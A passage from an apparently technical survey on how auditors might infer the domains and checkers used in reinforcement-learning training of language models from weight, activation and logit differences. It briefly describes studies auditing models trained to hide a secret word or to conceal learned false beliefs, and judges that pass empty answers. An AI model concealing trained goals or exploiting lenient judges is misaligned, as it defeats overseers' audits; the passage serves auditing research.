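| IMDB (film reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama 3B, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 1B, perplexity (lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The gains in the table show that the weight difference contains usable information about the training data, but it is less clear how much of that information concerns the data's content. On the 1B Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT. Morris and colleagues also used embeddings to measure the distance between the chosen texts and the real training set. On AG News, this distance was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT. To check the measure, they gradually replaced chosen texts with real training examples, and the distance fell to 0.685. SELECT therefore finds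 useful substitutes that, by this measure, don't look much like the original data.

The pool also limits what the method can find. Morris and colleagues searched a pool of Wikipedia passages for texts to train an AG News classifier, which reached 79 per cent accuracy. With a pool of film reviews, accuracy was 36 per cent. An auditor who searched a pool with no geometry problems would get the best available match without learning that geometry was missing.

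Counting how many selected examples come from each domain could give misleading estimates of domain shares, and the paper doesn't test this approach. If a typical code example has a gradient twice as long as a typical mathematics example's, half as many code examples produce the same movement. A method that matches the total movement would then tend to select too few code examples.

### Reading the difference in activations

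Activations can suggest a subject that the auditor had not thought to list. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They calculated how the middle layer's activations had changed and averaged the change over all the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any change that remains after averaging is a shift that occurs on almost any input.

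They interpreted this average shift with two techniques. Patchscope inserts it into the model while the model processes a short, artificial prompt, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the shift to the activations while the model writes. A model that had learned false facts about baking predicted words such as "Culinary" under Patchscope. When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista with text resembling a baking manual.

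Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give harmful advice in a narrow field, to hide a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, to prefer cats. GPT-5 received the Patchscope and steering results, sent up to five prompts to both versions of the model and tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad objective for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. It did worse on the details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on only 30 per cent of the models even with the activation results.

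These models had trained on very uniform data, and the trace faded quickly when the data became more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cake. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along this shift with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, and for two of the three models tested, the loss on ordinary text fell. Always favouring cake is much less useful when half the examples concern something else.

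The size of the trace therefore doesn't measure a domain's share. In another test, they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model for five false-fact datasets, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well as before. The false facts dominated the difference, whatever their share of the total training, probably because they were uniform and came last. An auditor who assumed that the strongest subject in the activations was the largest part of D could be seriously mistaken.

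### Ranking tokens by logit difference

Mixed training data cause less trouble for a method that uses the model's predictions directly. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They run about 1,000 ordinary texts through the models from before and after training, using only the first 30 positions of each text. At every position, they find the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after training, then rank tokens by how often each appears in these lists.

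Diff Mining can rank a token highly even if the model would almost never choose it. If "chocolate" goes from extremely unlikely to merely very unlikely in thousands of contexts, the ranking shows the change. Free generation would not, because it reveals only what a model is fairly likely to write.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on the baking model, adding up to two ordinary texts for every fine-tuning document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and GPT-5 got better grades when it used Diff Mining's results. The comparison covers one small model and one subject, so it is weak evidence about a training set with many domains.

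They also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The ranking contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "Kotlin" matched a belief about code in that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief about recipes. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are looser and might be partly luck.

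The choice of reference text affected the results. With multilingual text, many colour words appeared, which fits a belief about Spanish responses. With school mathematics problems, "odds" and "probability" appeared, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. This helps an auditor who is searching for subjects, but it makes the ranking a poor basis for estimating shares, because the proportion of contexts in which a token rises depends on which contexts the auditor chose.

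A variant of Diff Mining groups tokens whose logits tend to rise together. On a model that had learned false facts about both baking and code comments, it produced one group of baking words, one of mostly coding words, and one of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The weights of these groups don't give domain shares. The method represents the logit changes as a product of two tables, one giving each group's weight in each context and the other giving the tokens in each group. Doubling a group's weights and halving its token values leaves the product the same, so the weights have no natural scale for comparing groups. Even with an agreed scale, they would measure how much the logits rose on the reference text, not how many training examples caused the rise.

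Of the models Kocher and colleagues studied, the closest to a reasoning model was a Llama model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The top tokens were "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". This fine-tuning was supervised, but the result suggests that after RLVR, too, a style of reasoning shared by all the problems may change the logits more consistently than any one subject does.

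### What RL updates look like

WARP and SELECT depend on properties of the weight difference that may differ after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after their reinforcement learning stage. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

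Their sample includes models trained on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is not RLVR. But two reasoning models also fall within the range: R1-Zero, a much clearer case of RLVR, with 14 per cent of its weights changed, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a reference penalty, with 23 per cent changed. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the penalty has little effect on sparsity, which comes mainly from training on responses the model was already likely to give.

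Rounding could also explain some of the unchanged weights. The models use a 16-bit number format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a developer trains with more precise weights and rounds them before release, a change of less than about 0.00006 to a weight near 0.02 disappears from the released file. Many such changes could carry information about D that an auditor can no longer recover.

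Sparsity alone wouldn't stop WARP from working. Unchanged weights add nothing to the dot product in the alignment score, and even 20 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion weights. Sparsity may be a bigger problem for SELECT, which currently uses only the final layer. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly over nearly all the weight matrices, so most are in layers that SELECT doesn't use.

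The location of the changed weights seems unlikely to reveal the domain. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the overlap also exceeds chance when the training data differ, so part of the pattern seems to depend on the base model. An auditor would need the direction and size of the changes as well as their location.

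The updates Mukherjee and colleagues examined had nearly full rank, so no small set of directions can reproduce them exactly. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RLVR updates tend to avoid the principal directions of the weights, along which a weight matrix amplifies its input most. An auditor who kept only those directions to save computation could discard much of the evidence.

*Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of the RL models it compares are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, and for 7 billion dimensions the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.00001. The result alone therefore doesn't establish that each domain leaves its own direction in the weights, which would make shares easy to estimate. Testing for such directions requires models that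 started from the same base and differ only in their training data, and a comparison between runs on the same data with different seeds. If those runs are nearly orthogonal as well, the angles are not evidence of domain-specific directions.

### Replacing the loss with a policy gradient

WARP would also use the wrong gradient if applied directly to an RLVR model, because WARP computes the loss on a fixed answer and RLVR doesn't train on one.

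The natural replacement is the gradient of the average mark in each domain. For domain k, let

$$\hat J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_k}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat V_k(x,y)\big],\qquad a_k(\alpha)=\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta\hat J_k(\theta_\alpha),\;\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\big\rangle}{\lVert\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

where P_k is the auditor's probe set for the domain and V̂_k is the auditor's own checker. At each blend, the auditor would sample groups of responses to the probe problems, mark them, compute the policy gradient and measure its alignment with the weight change. The rest of WARP could stay the same. This adaptation is a derivation from WARP and the RLVR objective, not a published method.

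The calculus from the supervised version carries over. Averaged along the straight path, the alignment is

$$\int_0^1 a_k(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\frac{\hat J_k(\theta_{\text{trained}})-\hat J_k(\theta_{\text{base}})}{\lVert\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

With a 0/1 checker, the numerator is the change in the domain's pass rate. An auditor could get the same number with much less work by sampling answers from the two models and marking them. Weights and gradients would help only if the profile of scores along the path contained information that the total does not.

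The change in pass rate is a poor estimate of a domain's share. In the earlier example with equal practice in both domains, algebra's pass rate rose from 0.5 to about 0.72, while geometry's rose from 0.02 to about 0.027. Dividing D in proportion to these gains would give algebra 97 per cent instead of 50. Group-normalised gradients with very large groups would lower this estimate only to about 91 per cent.

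Looking at the start of the path might seem to avoid this problem. Suppose the domains use separate parameters and training takes one small step from the base. The step's component from domain k is ηD_k∇J_k, where η is the step size, D_k is the domain's share and J_k is its average mark under the real checker. If the auditor's checker is the same as the real one, the dot product with the domain's gradient is

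$$\big\langle\nabla J_k,\;\eta\,D_k\nabla J_k\big\rangle=\eta\,D_k\,\lVert\nabla J_k\rVert^2$$

Each score is now the domain's share multiplied by the squared length of its gradient. For domains with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9 but otherwise similar gradients, the squared lengths differ by a factor of (0.25/0.09)² ≈ 7.7, so two equally common domains would appear to have shares of 89 and 11 per cent. Dividing each score by the squared length of its gradient corrects the error in this idealised case, but when domains share parameters, each score also includes the effect of training on other domains.

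### The estimate depends on the assumed checker

The auditor's checker will rarely match the real one exactly. With separate parameters and one small step, dividing the dot product by the squared length of the auditor's gradient gives

$$\hat D_k\;\propto\;D_k\,\frac{\lVert\nabla J_k\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\hat J_k\rVert}\,\cos\varphi_k$$

where φ_k is the angle between the real policy gradient and the one from the auditor's checker. Both factors can distort the shares. Suppose training drew mathematics and code equally often, and the auditor has an exact copy of the mathematics checker. If the code checker gave twice the marks that the auditor assumes, code's estimated share is 67 per cent. If the marks were on the same scale but the real checker also rewarded something else, such as short programs, the gradients might have equal lengths but differ by 60 degrees. The cosine is then 0.5, and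 code's estimated share is 33 per cent. Group normalisation in the original training would remove the error from the scale of the marks but not the error from the angle.

If the real checker and the auditor's checker differ greatly, a domain's estimated share can be close to zero even if training drew on it often. For example, if the real checker mostly rewarded a format that the auditor's checker ignores, the gradients could be almost orthogonal. The score can even be negative if training rewarded answers that the auditor's checker fails.

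The method therefore estimates D for a given V. An auditor who is unsure of the checker could repeat the calculation with several plausible ones and report the shares for each. If the shares hardly change, the choice of checker may not matter much. Repeating the calculation doesn't help with domains that have no checker to copy, such as DeepSeek-R1's general prompts, where an auditor without the learned reward models would have to guess the marks.

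The calculation would also take a lot of compute. With three domains, 200 probe problems in each, 16 responses per problem and 15 blends, the auditor has to generate and mark 144,000 responses for one model. To train WARP's network as Huang and colleagues did, the auditor would need about 30 practice models with known shares, each with its own full RLVR run. Those runs would also need to use the suspect model's checker, since a network trained on models that learned from a different checker could misestimate the suspect model's shares.

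None of the papers that introduced WARP, SELECT, the activation-difference method and Diff Mining estimates domain shares for an RLVR-trained model. The policy-gradient version is also untested. A fair test would be to train several copies of one base model without a reference penalty, using the same checkers but different known shares of mathematics, code and logic. The estimates should have to beat both a guess of equal shares and the change in each domain's pass rate, because an auditor can get either without computing a gradient.

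## How training on one domain changes behaviour in others

A model that has improved at physics may have been trained only on mathematics. Even an accurate measurement of the drift in one domain combines the effects of training in that domain with the effects of training in others. The same difficulty arose in DIBA with single problems, because the model improved on easy problems outside the training set as well as those inside it. To estimate each domain's share of the training, an auditor has to know how much of the improvement in that domain came from training in the others.

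### Which scores rise with which training

The direct way to measure transfer is to train several copies of a model on one domain each and test every copy on every domain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* for mathematics, science, code, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model completes a job through a series of tool calls. They started from two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained each copy for 300 steps of GRPO with 128 prompts per step. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers the same five domains with 400 steps each, starting from a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after supervised tuning on 14 million examples.

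The table shows each benchmark's gain in points from training on its own domain, then its largest gain from training on any other domain.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 3.2 / 1.3 | 20.2 / 2.2 | 19.1 / 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.0 / 4.6 | 6.5 / 6.4 | 11.1 / 15.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 4.5 / 0.7 | 7.9 / 1.2 | 9.1 / 7.0 |
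| IFBench (instruction following) | 18.7 / 0.5 | 16.9 / 0.6 | 21.1 / 2.4 |
| BFCL v3 (agent tasks) | 8.3 / 1.0 | 6.3 / 0.2 | 9.1 / 0.6 |

Science training is the hardest to infer from a model's gains. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on mathematics helped about as much as training on science in two of the models and considerably more in the third. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that these questions may depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. An auditor who saw the 8B model gain about 6.5 points on GPQA could not tell whether the developer had used 50,000 science problems or none.

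Gains in instruction following and on agent tasks are much easier to attribute to training in those domains. No other kind of training raised IFBench scores by more than 2.4 points, so a rise of 17 points is good evidence that the developer trained on instruction following.

The effects also differ between models. Instruction-following training raised the AIME 2025 score by 9.2 points in the third model but slightly lowered it in the other two. Agent training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 7.0 points in the third model and by less than a point in the others. Both papers appear to have used the same 16,575 instruction-following prompts and 10,229 agent prompts, so the starting model is a likely reason for the difference, though the number of steps and other settings also differed.

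Practice in one domain can also lower scores in others. Instruction-following practice lowered the BFCL score of Wu and colleagues' 4B model by 9.8 points, more than agent practice had raised it, but lowered the 8B model's score by only 0.9. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, found smaller losses when they trained Qwen3-4B separately on mathematics, chat and instruction following. Chat practice lowered the average mathematics score by 1.9 points, and mathematics practice lowered the chat and instruction-following averages by about 1 point each. A domain in D could therefore show no gain because practice in another domain had cancelled it.

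Training on mathematics doesn't have one fixed effect. In the single-problem runs of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on one hard mathematics problem could raise or lower the MATH-500 score, depending on the problem. So an auditor who measures the effect of training on one set of mathematics problems can't assume that the developer's set had the same effect.

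### Recovery as a linear problem

The simplest correction for transfer assumes that each domain contributes in proportion to its share and that the contributions add up:

$$d=T\,w$$

Here w lists the domain shares, and d lists the drift in each domain. The entry in row j and column k of the transfer matrix T is the drift that domain j would have had if the whole run had used domain k. An auditor who knows T and measures d can solve for w. WARP trains a network on practice models to learn a more flexible relation of this kind.

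Here is an invented example with mathematics and science:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.7&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad d=\begin{pmatrix}0.90\\0.85\end{pmatrix}$$

A run on science alone would move mathematics by 0.8, and a run on mathematics alone would move science by 0.7. Suppose that the auditor measures 0.92 and 0.83 instead of the true drift. Solving the two equations gives

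$$\hat w_{\text{maths}}=\frac{0.92-0.8\times0.83}{1-0.8\times0.7}\approx0.58,\qquad \hat w_{\text{science}}=\frac{0.83-0.7\times0.92}{1-0.8\times0.7}\approx0.42$$

Errors of +0.02 and −0.02 in the drift produce errors of about +0.08 and −0.08 in the shares. If both measurements had been 0.02 too high, the shares would have been off by only about 0.01, because an equal error in both domains looks like slightly more training overall. The estimate depends mostly on the difference between the two domains, and transfer shrinks that difference.

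The stronger the transfer, the more an error in the measured drift distorts the estimated shares. If both off-diagonal entries equal t, drift errors of +0.02 in one domain and −0.02 in the other produce errors of ±0.02/(1 − t) in the shares. The size of these errors is 0.02 with no transfer, 0.10 at t = 0.8 and 0.40 at t = 0.95. At t = 1, the two domains move identically whatever the mix, so the shares cannot be identified.

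Real matrices vary over much of this range. The next table shows the mathematics and science gains from the two papers, each divided by the gain from training on the benchmark's own domain. The last column shows the result of applying the same opposite errors of 0.02.

| Starting model and measurement | Science practice on mathematics | Mathematics practice on science | Larger share error |
|---|---|---|---|
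| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2026 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Same models, AIME 2025 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA, AIME 2026 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised tuning, AIME 2025 | 0.26 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

LoRA is a less compute-intensive form of training that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. Using it halved one of the entries. Testing the same models on a different year's AIME had the same effect, but that difference is probably largely noise, since each AIME set has only 30 questions. An entry above 1, as in the last row, means training on mathematics helped science more than training on science did.

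Using the wrong matrix can make a model appear to have trained on a domain that it never trained on. For example, suppose an auditor applies the 4B matrix from the first row to the 8B model that trained only on mathematics. That model's drift is 1 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so inverting the matrix gives a science share of about 24 per cent. To avoid this error, the auditor would have to train practice models from the suspect's own base with a similar recipe. Wu and colleagues used 5,220 GPU-hours on the five 4B models and 4,670 on the five 8B ones.

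### Inverting a known mixture

Wu and colleagues also trained mixed models for 800 steps on all five domains in known proportions. They didn't try to recover the proportions, but their results are enough to test the linear model. The calculation below uses one benchmark per domain (AIME 2026 for mathematics). It builds T from the gains of the five single-domain models, then solves for the proportions that best explain the mixed model's gains.

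| Domain | True share | Estimate, 8B | Estimate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| Science | 22% | 1% | −10% |
| Code | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| Instruction following | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Agent tasks | 12% | 34% | 47% |

The conditions favour the auditor, who has practice models trained from the same base, on the same data and with the same checkers. Even so, the average error is about 9 percentage points for the 8B model and 17 for the 4B. Guessing 20 per cent for every domain would have been more accurate, with an error of 3.6 points.

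The estimate does not detect science training because mathematics practice already accounts for most of the rise on GPQA. The 4B estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in score. If the mixed model had scored one point higher on GPQA, science's estimated share would have risen from −10 to about 15 per cent, and that of mathematics would have fallen from 17 to about −2 per cent.

The error for agent tasks has a different cause. The 8B agent model trained on 38,400 agent prompts and gained 6.3 points on BFCL, while the mixed model trained on about 12,300 and gained 7.0. Training beyond the first several thousand prompts probably added little, but the linear model assumes steady returns, so it converts the large gain into a large estimated share of agent prompts. This saturation also makes T depend on the length of training. Practice runs of 300 steps may therefore be a poor guide to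 a suspect model that trained for 800, and an auditor rarely knows how many steps the suspect model trained for.

### When the effects don't add up

*Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains a stronger counterexample to the linear model. The researchers trained vision-language models to answer questions about images, with no reference penalty. They divided the training data into six categories, including charts, science and mathematics diagrams, and open-ended captioning with instruction following. For each category, they trained a separate model on 100,000 examples, and they trained another model on 100,000 examples drawn equally from all six.

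When Qwen2.5-VL was the starting model, training on any single category other than captioning lowered the captioning score by between 15.8 and 35.5 points. The score started at 64.8 out of 100, so training on captioning could have added at most 35.2. If the effect of mixed training were the average of the six single-category effects, the mixed model would have lost at least (5 × 15.8 − 35.2)/6 ≈ 7.3 points on captioning. Instead, it improved in every category, including captioning. A modest share of open-ended examples was apparently enough to prevent the loss that each of the other five categories caused alone.

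Sometimes training on one domain improves another only when the model trains on both. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on mathematics, code, science or instruction following alone changed the BFCL score by about half a point at most. The model trained only on agent tasks (the agent model) scored 59.1, and the model trained on all five domains scored 60.7. The paper's explanation is that responses in the other domains contain no tool calls, so a model can't learn tool use from them directly, but they help once it has learned tool use from agent tasks. A difference of 1.6 points between two runs of different lengths is weak evidence, though merging the agent model's weights with the code model's raised the score further, to 62.3.

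The "policy neighborhood" finding in the same paper suggests that comparing output probabilities instead of benchmark scores can also mislead an auditor looking for the practice model that most resembles the suspect. On problems from one domain, the researchers measured the KL divergence between each single-domain model and a merged model. They counted another domain as a neighbour if its model's divergence was at most 0.02 above that of the first domain's own model. Code counted as a neighbour on mathematics problems, but mathematics did not count as one on code problems.

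This asymmetry matched some of the merging results. Adding the code model to the mathematics model raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3, while adding the mathematics model to the code model lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 60.4. Instruction following did not fit the pattern. All four other domains counted as its neighbours, but merging with any of them slightly lowered the IFBench score. The right threshold is also an open question, according to the paper. Still, the measurements show that a model can behave on mathematics problems much like one trained only on code.

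### Domain directions in the weights

The domains look more distinct in the models' weights than in their benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of each single-domain model, then computed the cosine between these differences in one middle layer. The cosine between mathematics and science was 0.022 in the 4B models and 0.051 in the 8B models. It was about 0.01 between mathematics and code, and its absolute value was at most 0.0023 for every pair that included instruction following or agent tasks. The pairs in which training on either domain most improved benchmark scores in the other tended to have larger cosines.

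These values are small, but two random directions in a layer of 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of only about 0.0001. The mathematics and science updates therefore do overlap, though they are almost at right angles. A transfer matrix with off-diagonal entries of 0.05 would be very easy to invert. On GPQA, by contrast, the 8B mathematics and science models gained almost the same number of points, even though their updates had little in common.

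A comparison between random seeds is needed here too, but Wu and colleagues trained only one full model per domain from each base. If two mathematics models trained with different seeds also had a cosine of about 0.05, projecting the suspect's weight change onto the directions of five practice models would capture only a small part of that change, whatever the domain.

### Separating the training stages

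So far the base model has been the checkpoint from which RLVR started. Developers often release only the pretrained model and the final one, and the difference between those covers every stage in between. For a model with supervised tuning, preference tuning and then RLVR, the weight changes add up exactly:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}=(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})+(\theta_{\text{pref}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}})+(\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{pref}})$$

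Only the last bracket contains the change from RLVR. The same sum holds for changes in benchmark scores and in the log probability of a fixed text. An auditor needs θ_pref, the checkpoint from the end of preference tuning, to isolate the last bracket directly. The checkpoint from the end of supervised tuning is less useful, because the difference between it and the final model also includes the change from preference tuning.

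According to Barbero and colleagues, OLMo 2 went through supervised tuning on 939,000 examples, preference tuning on 378,000 and RLVR on 29,900. RLVR therefore supplied about 2 per cent of the post-training examples. That figure doesn't measure its share of the drift, because the model generates several responses to every RLVR problem and may see the problem more than once. Still, anyone who tried to infer the RLVR problems by comparing the final model with the pretrained one would mostly be looking at the effects of supervised and preference tuning.

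Benchmark scores from *To Mix or To Merge* show how much of the change can come before RLVR:

| Benchmark | Pretrained | After supervised tuning | After RLVR on all five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.7 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 16.5 | 55.9 | 63.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 20.1 | 42.7 | 53.6 |
| BFCL v3 | 29.7 | 50.1 | 60.7 |

Supervised tuning produced between 65 and 84 per cent of the total gain on these four benchmarks. Conversational agent examples made up about 2 per cent of the supervised data, while agent tasks made up about 12 per cent of the RLVR data.

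RLVR itself may consist of several stages, and later ones can undo earlier ones. Zhang, Wu and Lu trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts in each stage. The chat stage used a learned reward model instead of a verifiable reward. Their checkpoints make it possible to see what each stage did to the three average scores:

| Stage | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
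|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −0.8 | −1.1 | +9.9 |
| Chat | −4.6 | +6.6 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics | +14.2 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Whole run | +8.8 | +4.2 | +8.0 |

The checkpoints make it easy to identify the subject of each stage, because only that subject improved during the stage. The change over the whole run, taken alone, makes chat look like a much smaller part of training than the other two subjects, although every stage had the same number of prompts. The later stages also removed about a fifth of the gain from instruction-following practice.

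The order of training stages also matters. When Zhang, Wu and Lu moved chat to the end, mathematics gained 6.8 points over the whole run and chat gained 7.0. In the original order, the same prompts produced a mathematics gain about twice as large as the chat gain. The researchers report a single run for each order, and language models graded the chat answers, so the exact ratios are uncertain. To separate such stages, an auditor needs the checkpoint from each boundary between them, not only the one from just before RLVR.

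### Formats and procedures

Training on mathematics also improves accuracy in science because the two use many of the same skills. Habits that help with only one type of problem might spread less to other domains. These include how a model lays out its answer and the procedures it goes through first, such as reading values off a chart's axes.

Sarch and colleagues provide the best evidence that these habits differ. They gave each model trained on a single category a balanced set of problems from all six, and recorded how often it showed each of 34 reasoning behaviours. The model trained on diagrams from science and mathematics backtracked in 48 per cent of its responses, compared with an average of 27 per cent. The model trained to locate and count objects showed self-awareness (for example, by commenting on what it knew) in 49 per cent, compared with an average of 73 per cent. All the models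 answered problems from the same categories, so these differences must come from training.

Another of their tests looks stronger but is harder to interpret. They extracted short descriptions of skills from the models' reasoning, such as "apply arc length formula", and trained a simple classifier to identify the category that each skill came from. It was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. But the skills for each category came from a model that had trained on that category and was working on problems from it. A model that had never practised geometry would also mention arc length when a question asked for it, so the classifier may have detected the type of question rather than the effect of training.

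Sarch and colleagues report that the models' skills differ clearly even when they all answer problems from the same category. For example, the model trained on spatial tasks relied more on mental simulation, and the one trained on object location relied more on visual checks. This is the comparison an auditor needs, but the researchers describe it with lists of common skills and give no classification accuracy for it.

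Training a model to answer in one format can greatly change its behaviour, including in domains it wasn't trained on. When Sarch and colleagues left captioning and instruction following out of training and rewarded only short answers inside tags, the model began to answer everything tersely, and its score on open-ended tasks fell from 64.8 to 26.8. Such a drop is good evidence that training contained few open-ended prompts. But an auditor couldn't tell from it which of the five remaining categories the developer used, because training on any of them can cause it. Better instructions in the prompt brought the score back up to 47.7, so the size of the drop depends partly on how the auditor words the prompt.

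Training problems are harder to infer from a model's habits when it trained on a mixture of categories than when it trained on one. The model trained on all six categories explicitly chose a strategy in 80 per cent of its responses, while the single-category models averaged 71 per cent. If mixing simply averaged their habits, we would expect a figure closer to 71. Habits may therefore help to show that a problem type was present, but using their frequencies to estimate each type's share of the training problems would require another transfer matrix, which might be no more linear than the one for accuracy.

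## What the drift leaves undecided about the checker

Every method for estimating domain shares needed some assumption about the checker. An auditor would like to recover the checker too, but can recover only part of it from the drift. A checker is a rule that covers every possible response to every possible problem, but it affected the model only through the marks it gave to responses the model wrote during training.

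Suppose two developers train the same base model with GRPO, using the same problems, order and random seed but different checkers. If both checkers produce the same advantages in the first batch, the first update is the same, so both models write the same responses to the second batch. If the advantages also match in every later batch, the final weights are identical, and nobody can tell the checkers apart by examining them.

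Checkers can disagree on several kinds of cases without changing the advantages. The simplest case is a problem that never came up in training. A checker may mishandle every probability question, but if D contained none, the model can't have learned anything from the fault.

The drift also can't show how the checker would have marked responses the model never wrote during training. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer to some problem once in a thousand attempts. If training draws the problem three times and samples 16 responses each time, the chance that the unusual answer appears at all is under 5 per cent, so how the checker would have marked it probably won't affect the training.

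Disagreement also has no effect in a group whose responses all pass or all fail. When a problem's reference answer is wrong, every response will usually fail. If the model never gives the answer in the faulty reference, the error doesn't affect the drift. Wrong references are fairly common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports them in 11 per cent of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

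### Three checkers that train the same model

For example, a problem might have the reference answer 1/2. A string matcher passes only answers that match the reference character for character. A symbolic checker passes any mathematically equal answer. A lenient judge, another language model, passes any answer it rates as correct. During training, the model gives eight responses to the problem, with final answers of 1/2 five times, 1/3 twice and 2 once.

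| Final answer | Times sampled | String matcher | Symbolic checker | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| 1/3 | 2 | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | 1 | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.5 | 0 | fail | pass | pass |
| "about a half" | 0 | fail | fail | pass |
| a colon and nothing else | 0 | fail | fail | pass |

Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved the exact response in the last row. But the model wrote none of the answers in the bottom three rows, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, whichever checker the developer used.

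If one of the five right answers had been 0.5, the string matcher would have failed it. That answer's advantage would have been −1 instead of +0.77, so training would have depended on which checker was used. The symbolic checker and the judge would still have been indistinguishable.

Checkers in use differ a good deal. In one audit in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. In another study in the survey, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 per cent and no false positives on MATH-500, while a language-model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 per cent.

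The choice of problems can hide such differences. DAPO used only problems with integer answers, for which a string matcher and a symbolic checker will rarely give different results. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. AIME answers never exceed 999, so a developer who trained only on AIME problems could have used this checker without the fault affecting the model.

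### At most one bit per response

The marks also have a limited capacity. For a given base model, problem list and random seed, the final weights depend on V only through the marks, so they can't contain more information about V than the marks do. If a response passes with probability p, a binary mark carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit when the pass rate p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. A run of 400,000 rollouts, or sampled responses, therefore carries at most 400,000 bits about the checker V, which is 50 kilobytes. The limit falls to about 23 kilobytes if nine in ten responses pass, and to about 4 if 99 in a hundred pass. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, with 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, comes to about 670 kilobytes at one bit per response. Graded rewards can carry more than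 one bit each. The developer's choice of problems may also reveal something about the checker, as DAPO's integers do, and these limits don't count that information.

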